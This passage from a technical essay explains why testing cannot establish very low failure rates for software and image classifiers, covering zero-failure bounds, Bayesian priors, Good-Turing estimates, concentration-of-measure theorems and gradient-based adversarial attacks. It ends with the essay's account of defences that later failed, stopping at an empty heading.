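Butler and Finelli also found an exception. The test may be short if a system rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. For a system that gets one input a month and can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, they calculated an average wait of 16 days. An image classifier has some of this advantage, since a computer can feed it stored photographs much faster than one camera would. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must work out whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. For a target of one in a billion, one person would need more than 400 years to check three billion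 pictures, working at one picture per second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year.

Building several systems and letting them vote would get around the limit if their failures were independent. For example, if three such systems each fail on one input in a million, two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion, a rate that can be calculated by multiplication instead of measured by testing. Butler and Finelli object that there is little basis for assuming independence, because programming errors come from human reasoning, not physical wear. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent.

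Testing for independence doesn't solve the problem, because joint failures can be too rare to observe and still matter. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in ten million hours. A hundred-year test would probably include no joint failure. An engineer who concluded from this that the programs fail independently would estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Independence looks at least as doubtful for neural networks. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, more than half of the directions that fooled one simple network also fooled another.

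Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. Assume that a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and that the observer had no opinion about its failure rate beforehand. On their way of representing such ignorance, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An observer must therefore have already seen a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of seeing a billion more. If we count images instead of hours, a classifier that has labeled 10,000 images with no errors has a 50% chance of getting the next 10,000 all right and a 1% chance of getting the next million all right.

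How low a failure rate anyone can show depends on the system, how much testing is feasible and what other evidence there is. Some readers thought the article had set a fixed limit for all tests, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000, but Littlewood and Strigini denied this in 2011. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in ten million, and for a reactor proposed twenty years later the figure was one in a billion.

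*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the same arithmetic to driverless cars. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. If deaths do occur, and the aim is to measure the rate to within 20%, the distance rises to 8.8 billion miles and the time to about 400 years. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at that point. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show an acceptable injury rate.

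These calculations depend on the same premises as the ones for images. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) calls the RAND study dated and lists reasons to doubt what such mileage proves. Every software update or change in roads and traffic may invalidate the experience collected before it. The human death rate used for comparison also varies widely with circumstances. A fleet that drives 275 million miles under dozens of software versions has, in the worst case, tested each version over only a few million miles.

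### What earlier knowledge adds

A tester usually knows something about a system before the test. The zero-failure bound leaves this knowledge out, but Bayesian statistics includes it. The tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates, and uses the test result to update it to a posterior. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) applies this method to software, with formulas that combine the results of random tests with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the failure rate.

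The usual prior is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b. Winkler and colleagues explain that Beta(a, b) is equivalent to having already seen a errors in a + b cases. After n further cases without an error, the posterior is Beta(a, b + n), with mean a/(a + b + n). The following figures are for a test of 10,000 images with no errors.

| Prior | Average error rate after the test | 95% upper limit |
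|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 0.010% | 0.030% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior | 0.005% | 0.019% |
| Beta(5, 95), like 5 errors in 100 images | 0.050% | 0.091% |
| Beta(1, 999,999), like 1 error in a million images | 0.0001% | 0.0003% |

If all error rates are treated as equally likely before the test, the upper limit is practically the same as the one from the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to represent having no opinion, gives a limit about a third lower. Winkler and colleagues found that with priors of the form Beta(a, a), the limit can be brought arbitrarily close to zero by shrinking a. The choice of prior matters here even with a lot of data, unlike in most problems, because a acts as a number of errors assumed before the test, and a test with no failures adds none to it.

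Someone who starts with a well-founded opinion about the risk can conclude much more from the same data. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues suppose that a doctor expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the doctor's upper limit is 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three.

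However, most of this confidence was there before the test. In the last row of the table, 10,000 images without an error lower the average error rate by only about 1%, from one in a million to one in 1.01 million. In a similar example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer can believe after a 1,000-hour test that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they essentially believed it already. Long experience with very similar systems, for instance, can justify such a belief, but then that experience is the evidence that needs checking.

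Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affected roughly one baby in 250,000. The probability that she had it depended on the test's false-alarm rate. The rule of three puts that rate at no more than 0.023%, and using this figure gives a 1.8% probability of the disorder. A false-alarm rate of zero would give 100%. After consulting experts on the test, the researchers settled on an average rate of one in 14,000, which gives 5.3%, so using the upper bound would have understated the child's risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, which discusses the same rule, adds that when a calculation combines several such bounds, the result is more pessimistic than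 their stated 5% level implies.

### Failures of a type not yet seen

When a test does find errors, the next error may be of a new type. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability of this from the number of types that have appeared exactly once.

Suppose a classifier makes 20 errors in a test of 10,000 images. Eight are cats labelled as dogs, five are trucks labelled as cars, three are birds labelled as aeroplanes, two are deer labelled as horses, one is a frog labelled as a bird and one is a ship labelled as an aeroplane. Two of the 20 errors belong to types that appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate is that about 2/20, or 10%, of further errors will be of a new type. Per image, the estimated chance of a new type of error is 2/10,000, or 0.02%.

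We can see why this works by removing one of the 20 errors at random and treating it as if it hadn't happened yet. Its type would be new only if none of the other 19 errors shared it, which is true only of the frog and the ship. The chance of a new type is therefore 2 in 20, and the chance for the 21st error should be about the same.

The estimate depends on how the tester sorts errors into types. It is 100% if every error counts as its own type because no two pictures are identical, and zero if all errors count as one type. An estimate of zero doesn't mean that new types are impossible, just as a test with no errors doesn't mean that errors are impossible.

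Ecologists use the Good-Turing estimate to work out how likely the next insect in a rainforest survey is to belong to a new species. Böhme applied the method to fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of machine-made inputs to make it crash. Each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashed. Harmless paths count as species too, so the method is useful even before anything has gone wrong. Any new type of crash would be a new species, so the probability of finding a new species is an upper limit on the probability of finding a new type of crash.

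He ran a fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found no crashes, and 447 paths through the code had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million.

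The Good-Turing estimate gives a weaker limit on crashes than the zero-failure bound. If the inputs were independent draws, the rule of three would give a limit of about five in 100 million after the first 12 hours, roughly 150 times lower. But the Good-Turing estimate also shows how much of the program's behaviour is still unexplored, so a tester can decide whether to continue. After a day, AFL needed an average of 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes, to find one new path.

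Estimates of the total number of paths were less steady in this example. After 12 hours, a related formula that also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice gave an estimate of about 1,430 undiscovered paths. After a week, AFL had found only about 450 of them, and the formula's estimate of the number left had fallen to 16.

AFL's inputs aren't independent draws, because it builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme found that the estimates worked reasonably well anyway. However, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) describes a later study in which existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs for fuzzers of this kind. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes using artificial programs, whose reachable code is known, to check estimates of how much code a fuzzer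 can reach.

Böhme also stresses that his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Some file formats begin with a fixed code, and a fuzzer that never produces the code never reaches the part of the program that requires it. Tests on ordinary photographs can miss adversarial examples in a similar way. If only one photograph in a trillion is an adversarial example, such examples add only a trillionth to the chance that the next image produces a new type of error, even if every photograph in the test has an adversarial example very close to it.

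## Why errors missed by sampling can lie close to most images

The comparison with rational numbers shows that errors can be too rare for a random test to find and still lie close to every image. Errors can also lie close to most images without being finely scattered. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a single region with a smooth boundary can contain a tiny share of the points and still be close to most of the others.

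### Concentration of measure

Suppose someone sorts all 32×32 colour images into two equal groups, darker and brighter, by adding up their 3,072 values, each scaled from 0 to 1. A uniformly drawn image almost always has an average value very close to 0.5, because its high and low values cancel out. For half of all images, changing every value by less than one brightness step is therefore enough to move the image into the other group. The L2 length of that change is at most 0.2, while two uniformly drawn images are typically about 23 apart. A change of L2 length 0.95 is enough for 99.9% of images.

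Any other way of halving the space has a similar result. In many high-dimensional spaces, a set that holds half of the probability lies close to almost everything outside it, which mathematicians call concentration of measure. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses a version for images with values between 0 and 1. If a set contains at least half of all possible images, at least 99.4% of images are within an L2 distance of 1 from it. This holds at any image size, although two uniformly drawn 224×224 images are about 158 apart.

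By the same inequality, even if the set contains only one in a trillion of all images, at least half of all images lie within a distance of 2.8 of it. A test on 10,000 uniformly drawn images would almost certainly miss a set this small.

### Noisy copies of one photograph

Uniformly drawn images are static, so a more relevant test adds random noise to one photograph and counts how often the network mislabels the result. With Gaussian noise, every value changes by an independent amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality links the error rate on such copies to their distance from an error. If a share μ of the copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within an L2 distance of

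−σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

from an error. Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve to its left. For 1%, it is −2.33.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the example of adding noise with σ = 0.1 to CIFAR-10 images. Each image has 3,072 values, so the noise moves a copy about 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, from the original photograph. If the network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error, which is less than a twentieth of their distance from the original.

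| Share of noisy copies that are errors | At least half of the copies lie within | Error-free copies needed to show that the share is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 300 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 3 billion |
| 1 in 10^23 | 1.0 | 3 × 10^23 |

The last column of the table follows from the rule of three. For most copies to be more than 1.0 away from any error, the error rate would have to be below about one in 10^23, and nobody can test enough copies to show that. Even errors that rare might be close to most copies, because the inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance.

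The distances are so short because the noise is spread across thousands of directions. Suppose the errors are all the images beyond a flat boundary 0.23 from the photograph. Random noise has length 5.5, but it typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary, so it crosses the boundary 1% of the time. By the inequality, an error set of any other shape with the same probability is at least as close to the typical noisy copy.

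This applies to the noisy copies, and the original photograph can be much further from an error. For example, suppose a network mislabels every image more than 5.7 away from the photograph and no others. It then mislabels about 1% of the noisy copies, and the typical copy is only 0.16 from an error, but the photograph is 5.7 from one. The distance from the photograph equals the distance in the formula only if the boundary between correctly labeled and mislabeled images is flat near the photograph.

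Ford and colleagues tested how close real decision boundaries are to flat. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the error nearest the original image. If the boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33 times the noise level. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came close to this. The largest deviation was for a robust CIFAR-10 network, whose errors were further away than predicted. For one photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error 0.246 from the photograph, and a search found one at 0.189. But another search, which accepted any wrong label, found an error only 0.024 away, so the errors found by adding noise may not include the nearest ones.

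They also searched from the noisy copies, where the inequality holds whatever the shape of the boundary. The errors of all five networks they examined were nearly as far from the copies as their error rates allowed. Making these networks much more robust at noisy images would therefore require reducing their errors in noise, which is difficult. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.15, and it was 99.9% accurate on its training images but only 77.5% accurate on new images with the same noise. They found one exception to the link between noise and small deliberate changes, a robust MNIST network that tolerated small changes better than an ordinary one but was no better in noise, because its boundary was not close to flat.

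### Adversarial Spheres

Nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs, so it is hard to calculate how far a photograph must be from the nearest error. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduces a task whose distribution can be written down. Each input is a point with 500 coordinates on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A network has to tell which sphere the point is on, and the point's distance from the centre always gives the correct answer.

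They trained a network on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million new ones from each sphere. It made no errors, so by the rule of three its error rate on each sphere was at most three in ten million. They then searched for errors by following the network's gradient from random starting points, moving the point back onto its sphere after every step so that its correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

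Every error the search found was a point on the sphere, as likely as any other point to appear in a random test. The random test missed these errors because they make up a tiny share of the sphere, but they are close to typical points, which is why the search could find them.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable for any classifier that makes errors on the inner sphere at more than a minute rate. To keep errors as far as possible from the other points, one would gather them into a cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator, since each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap with even a small share of the surface therefore has to extend almost to the equator. With an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to an error is at most about

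Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

At an error rate of three in ten million, this is 0.22. For the average distance to be 0.36, twice what the search found, the error rate would have to be about four in 10^16 or lower.

They also trained 60 networks with three designs and different amounts of data. One design had eight layers and 29 million adjustable numbers, while another was very simple. Despite this difference, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum wherever they could measure the error rate, so these networks had not learned an unusually scattered set of errors.

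The simple design shows how a network can be right about almost every point even when many of its coefficients are wrong. It squares the 500 coordinates (after a rotation), multiplies each square by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. It is right about every point only if all 500 coefficients are between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random ones, yet more than 300 coefficients were outside this range. Each coordinate contributes so little at a random point that the coefficients average out to give the correct answer. The network is wrong at points that lie mostly along an axis whose coefficient is outside the range, but a random point is extremely unlikely to lie there. They estimated the error rate at 10^−11 or lower.

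One such network started with correct coefficients and was then trained further. Its average score improved, but after 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples. Training optimizes average performance, and errors this improbable hardly affect the average.

In repeats of the first experiment with 10 to 90 dimensions, the search found no errors by the end of training. That doesn't prove there were none, but it fits the explanation.

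Geometry forces errors to lie close to most points only if the classifier makes errors, and this task can be solved without any. The simple network learned perfect coefficients when it had 50 million training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method needs only a modest sample. The method uses the fact that two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. It connects all pairs closer than a threshold between these distances, which joins the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated, even after small deliberate changes.

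### Theorems about every classifier

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended this argument from spheres to any space with concentration of measure. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of such a space, at least half of the space lies within a short distance of an error. Because that half is a large set, nearly all of the rest lies within a short distance of it. This holds for any type of classifier and any shape of error set.

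One example is pictures in which every pixel is independently black or white with equal probability. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) calculated in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of such pictures with n pixels, flipping about 1.17 × √n pixels is enough to make it wrong on half of all such pictures. For a picture of 10,000 pixels, this is 117 pixels, or 1.2%. Twice as many flips are enough for 99% of pictures.

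The broadest of these theorems, from Dai and Gifford's *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021), covers any rule that assigns labels to all possible images of a given size, including the labels a person would give. If a label applies to no more than half of all 224×224 colour images, fewer than 2.3% of the images with that label keep it under every possible change to about 584 of their 150,528 values. The result follows from counting images, so it doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

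To include human vision, Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room with a monitor. The person labels each new image or leaves it unlabelled, and a computer stores the answer in case the image appears again. The person and computer together form a classifier. If the person leaves static unlabelled, more than half of all images have no label, and the theorem applies to the rest. A small change can therefore turn most of the images the person would label into images they would leave unlabelled.

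Nobody can improve this theorem by more than a constant factor without making assumptions about the classifier. Dai and Gifford show this with a classifier that labels images dark or bright by their total brightness. Its labels stay the same under changes nearly as large as the theorem permits.

### Changes that people would notice

The changes in these theorems can be easy to see. Each of the 584 changed values may go from black to full brightness. Dai and Gifford give the example of a thin line drawing of a parachute on top of a photograph, which alters few pixels but is obvious to people at once. For 32×32 images, their theorem gives an L2 change of about 3.4, nearly seven times the 0.5 that RobustBench allows. So the theorem does not rule out a person or a network whose labels never change within the usual limit.

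The theorem also counts every possible image equally. Photographs are a negligible share even of the images a person would label. Most of the others are presumably barely recognisable shapes in static, which a small change could easily make unrecognisable. The theorem would still be true if no small change to any photograph altered the label a person gave it.

The result is even weaker for the L-infinity distance, which much of the field uses. Shafahi and colleagues point out that when image values lie between 0 and 1, no value can change by more than 1, so their general bound is almost uninformative. The bound becomes more useful if a class occupies a very small part of the input space. With a thousand ImageNet classes, at least one must occupy no more than a thousandth of that space.

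### Photographs are not spread evenly

Concentration of measure makes errors unavoidable only if images are spread widely through the input space. Shafahi and colleagues include this condition in their main theorem. Let U be the highest probability density of a class, compared with a density of 1 for uniformly drawn images. If a classifier assigns the class to no more than half of the input space, then the probability that a random image from the class is an error, or has a different label within an L2 distance ε, is at least

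1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the class is spread evenly over the input space, U is 1, and with ε = 0.5 the probability is at least 93%. If U is 16, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative because no probability is below zero.

Photographs are far more concentrated than that. Guth and colleagues estimate that about one in 10^17,000 possible 64×64 images is natural, so U is roughly 10^17,000. With that value, the theorem gives no guarantee for changes smaller than about 79, which is more than the distance between two images of pure static, about 45. For natural images, then, the theorem guarantees only that replacing the entire picture can change the label.

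Shafahi and colleagues separated the effect of image size from that of concentration by enlarging MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This added dimensions, but they proved that the limits on robustness stayed the same once they scaled the allowed perturbation with the size of the image. They also compared enlarged digits with 3,136 values to CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072. Networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, even after training against adversarial examples. The researchers attribute this partly to the photographs being more varied and less concentrated. The comparison doesn't prove that explanation, because photographs are also harder to classify in other ways.

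Gilmer and colleagues found direct evidence that the bound for spheres doesn't carry over to MNIST. Digits vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, whereas a sphere is the same in every direction. They placed an imaginary error set at the far end of a direction in which digits vary most. It contained 1% of the digits, but its average distance from a digit was 6.59. The errors of a real network with an error rate of 0.7% were only 1.3 away on average. They could have been much further away without being any rarer, so geometry alone doesn't explain why they were so close.

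Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved a version of this objection in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They showed that a classifier can be robust over a meaningful distance only if the images of at least one class are packed into an extremely small part of the input space. They call this property concentration, though it is roughly the opposite of concentration of measure. If the images of every class are packed in this way and the classes are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. It assigns each class's label to everything near that class. Pal and colleagues suggest that natural images meet the condition, partly because people classify them robustly, but they assume this human robustness rather than show it. Their proof also doesn't provide a way to find the robust classifier.

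The theorems therefore don't settle whether errors close to most photographs are unavoidable. Shafahi and colleagues call the question ill-posed because the answer depends on the data and on the type and size of the change. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes attempts to measure how concentrated real datasets are and to calculate limits on robustness from the results. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a textbook from July 2026, still presents the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

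### What counts as an error

Some of the theorems are about wrong labels and others only about changed labels. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions of a successful attack, which differ in what they compare with the classifier's label for the changed image:

- the correct label of the changed image;
- the classifier's own label for the original image;
- the correct label of the original image.

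The definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original image and the change was too small to alter the correct label. This is usually a reasonable assumption for faint changes to photographs. But suppose a classifier always correctly decides whether an image is darker or brighter than mid-grey. A tiny change can move most images of random static from one side of mid-grey to the other, which also changes their correct label. This classifier has no errors under the first definition, but nearly every image has an adversarial example under the other two.

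Dai and Gifford's theorem is about changed labels. If a small change makes a picture of a cat unrecognisable to a person, the person may be right both times. The theorem therefore shows that any way of dividing up the input space has boundaries close to many images, but not that human vision makes errors. The sphere result is about actual errors, but it doesn't apply to a classifier that makes none.

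*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) studies limits on robustness that hold even for a classifier with no ordinary errors. The simplest case is a cat picture and a dog picture that differ by less than twice the attacker's budget. An attacker can change either one into the image halfway between them. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it must be wrong about one of the two altered pictures. Such a limit depends on how close the classes are, and no test of a particular network can reveal it.

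### Errors off the data manifold

An adversarial change may move an image off the data manifold, the thin sheet that photographs occupy. The errors in the sphere experiment were on the manifold, but this may be unusual. It's hard to check with photographs because nobody can say exactly which images are on the manifold.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, therefore made a dataset in which they could check this. A program draws a curve in a 60×60 picture, and the network has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A list of numbers determines the curve's shape. Small changes to these numbers always produce another valid picture, and a computer can work out its correct label. The researchers trained a network on more than 66 million pictures, about 55 times as many as in the ImageNet training set, without repeating any. The network classified about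 98.75% of new pictures correctly.

They then attacked it in two ways. When they changed the pixels directly by an L2 distance of 0.15, equivalent to less than one brightness step per pixel, accuracy fell to 12.86%. When they changed only the numbers behind the curve, so that every picture stayed on the manifold, accuracy was still 94.8% under the most effective attack.

The errors that remained were mostly on hard pictures. About half of the network's ordinary errors were extremely close to a picture with the opposite correct answer, compared with 6% of all pictures. Many of these curves came so near to crossing themselves, or crossed so slightly, that people would find them difficult too. The errors from the attack on the manifold were also closer than average to the true dividing line, and most pictures were not close to any error the attack could find. These results are strong evidence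 that a small error rate does not always put errors next to typical images.

Kindermans and Staats also removed most of the errors that lie off the manifold. They trained another network with Gaussian noise of 0.08 per pixel, so that it learned the correct label for a thick layer around the manifold. The same pixel attack then reduced its accuracy only to 92.84%, instead of 12.86%.

This success may not extend to photographs. With 120×120 pictures, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell to 88.52% under an attack of the same strength per pixel. The researchers expect the amount of data needed to keep growing with image size. Photographs also have ambiguous labels, and Ford and colleagues gained much less from training with noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats also did not prove that no further errors exist, because their accuracy figures depend on the errors their attacks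 found.

### How many samples it takes to cover a region

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain mathematically why classifiers can be right on the manifold and wrong just beside it. They compare the manifold with the "tube" around it, which contains every image within the budget of some point on the manifold. The manifold may have only 20 dimensions, but the tube has as many as the input space, because images can leave the manifold in all the other directions.

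Suppose a training method guarantees correct labels only within the budget of each training image. How many images does it need to cover the whole tube? For a flat k-dimensional manifold in d dimensions, with sides L times as long as the budget, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the number is at least

π^(−k/2) × Γ(d/2 + 1) / Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) × L^k

The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions. For large d, the number grows roughly in proportion to d^(k/2).

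CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, and k = 20 is within the range that Pope and colleagues estimated for them. With these values, covering the tube takes at least 8 × 10^26 images, even if each side of the manifold is only as long as the budget. Covering just the manifold then takes about ten million images, whatever the value of d. Doubling the side length multiplies both numbers by about a million.

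By the same calculation, searching for errors around 10,000 test images examines almost none of the tube, even if every search is perfect. A random sample can still give a good estimate of how often such errors lie close to natural images, but it can't rule out errors between the samples.

A classifier needs fewer examples if it treats untested places sensibly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each image the label of the closest training image. When the training images are dense enough, the region belonging to each one extends far from the manifold in the directions an attacker would use. For two flat, parallel manifolds, this classifier needs at least 2^(k/2) times fewer images than a method that guarantees correct labels only near each training image, or about a thousand times fewer when k = 20.

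## What a failed search for errors shows

A random test will almost certainly miss errors that make up a billionth of the images around a photograph, so researchers search for them with an attack, which repeatedly changes the photograph in whatever way makes the network's answer worse. A successful attack produces one error, which anyone can confirm by running the network on the altered image, but unlike random sampling, it doesn't estimate how common such errors are. An attack that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because either there are no errors or the attack was bad at finding them.

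### Projected gradient descent

The most widely used attack is projected gradient descent. The attacker needs access to the network's internal numbers, and a loss, an error score that rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the steps are:

1. Move each of the 3,072 colour values by a random amount of up to eight brightness steps.
2. Run the network on the result and calculate the gradient, which gives the direction in which each value would have to move to raise the loss.
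3. Move every value a small fixed amount in that direction, for example two brightness steps.
4. If any value is now more than eight steps from the original photograph, set it back to the eight-step limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then check whether the network's label is wrong.

In symbols, with y for the correct label, L for the loss and α for the step size, each round is

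x_(t+1) = Proj(x_t + α × sign(∇L(x_t, y)))

A colour value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it has reached 107 and the gradient still points upwards, the next step takes it to 109 and the projection returns it to 108. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rounds when training networks on adversarial examples and 40 in many of its tests. The altered panda came from a single round without the random start.

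Random changes seldom move an image far towards an error, and following the gradient avoids this problem. If the loss depends equally strongly on all 3,072 values, moving each value eight steps up or down at random typically has a 55th of the effect of moving each one eight steps in the direction that increases the loss. The chance that a random change has even a tenth of the effect of following the gradient is about one in 66 million.

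But the attack can also get stuck at an image where every small step lowers the loss, even though there is an error elsewhere within the budget. This can happen because the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current image.

### The power of a search

Researchers usually attack a whole test set. Suppose a network labels 9,000 of 10,000 random test images correctly, and an attack finds errors within the perturbation budget for 4,000 of those. The measured robust accuracy is then 50%. Apart from a sampling error of about one percentage point, the true robust accuracy can't be higher, but it can be much lower, because the attack may have missed errors near the other 5,000 images. If the attack finds an error for 80% of the images that have one nearby, then 5,000 of the 9,000 images have errors nearby and the true robust accuracy is 40%.

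That 80% is the power of the search, the probability that it finds an error if there is one within the budget. It also determines how much a failed search should change someone's mind about a single image. Let p be the probability, before the search, that an error exists, and let w be the power. After a failed search, the probability is

p(1 − w) / (1 − pw)

Suppose the probability p that an error exists within the budget is 50% before the search. If a search with a power of 0.9 fails, the probability drops to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Now suppose the search instead tries 10,000 random changes, and that errors, if they exist, make up one in ten million of the images within the budget. This search has a power of about 0.001, so its failure lowers the probability only to 49.97%.

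Low power also weakens results on a whole test set. If an attack with a power of 0.001 fails on all 10,000 images, then by the zero-failure bound it would succeed on at most 0.03% of photographs. But up to 30% of photographs could still have an error within the budget.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo bases her account of severe testing on a similar idea. She holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. For the claim that no error lies within the budget, this probability is the power of the search. Mayo's account doesn't need the starting probability of 50%, which is arbitrary in this example, but it leads to the same comparison. The search with a power of 0.9 is a fairly severe test, while the 10,000 random changes hardly test the claim.

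In practice, nobody knows the power in advance. Suppose a tester thinks the attack is equally likely to have a power of 0.9 or to be useless because of something in the network. One failure then lowers the probability of an error from 50% to 35%. Repeating the same attack can't lower it below 33%, since every run would fail if the attack is useless. Trying a different attack that doesn't share the weakness helps more. If it has a power of only 0.5 and also fails, the probability falls from 33% to 20%.

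### Robustness claims that later failed

Attacks often failed even though errors remained. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples from one leading conference, leaving out those with mathematical guarantees. Seven had made the gradient useless to attackers without removing the errors. The paper's own attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially.

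Rounding is a simple way to get this effect. If a program rounds each colour value before passing the image to the network, a tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. But the rounded image looks almost the same as the original, and the network is as easy to fool as before. Athalye and colleagues therefore kept the rounding when they ran the network but ignored it when they calculated the gradient. For defences that altered the image at random before classifying it, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

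They also listed five signs that an attack isn't working properly:

- a single large step finds more errors than many small ones;
- an attacker who sees only the network's outputs does better than one who can read its internal numbers;
- the attack sometimes fails even with an unlimited budget;
- random changes cause errors where the attack finds none;
- a larger budget doesn't lead to more errors.

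Each of these checks the attack's power in a case where the tester knows what a good attack would achieve. With an unlimited budget, for instance, the attacker can replace an image of a cat with one of a dog, so an attack that still fails has missed a change that would work. The checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it doesn't cover every way gradients can mislead.

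By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence also designed attacks specifically against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, almost all of which had already been tested this way. They didn't need new techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what attack the new one required.

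One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest outputs in each layer, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps up and down and the gradient is accurate only very close to the image. The inventors had reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 for the version also trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 small random changes to the image at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

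Another defence was designed to detect adversarial images rather than classify them correctly. Its inventors had noticed that known attacks produce images whose scores react unusually to random noise, and they reported detecting 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then made adversarial images with scores like those of ordinary photographs. The network mislabelled all of them and the detector caught none. The errors that an attack finds share features that come from the search, so they are a poor basis for generalising about the errors that exist.

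### AutoAttack

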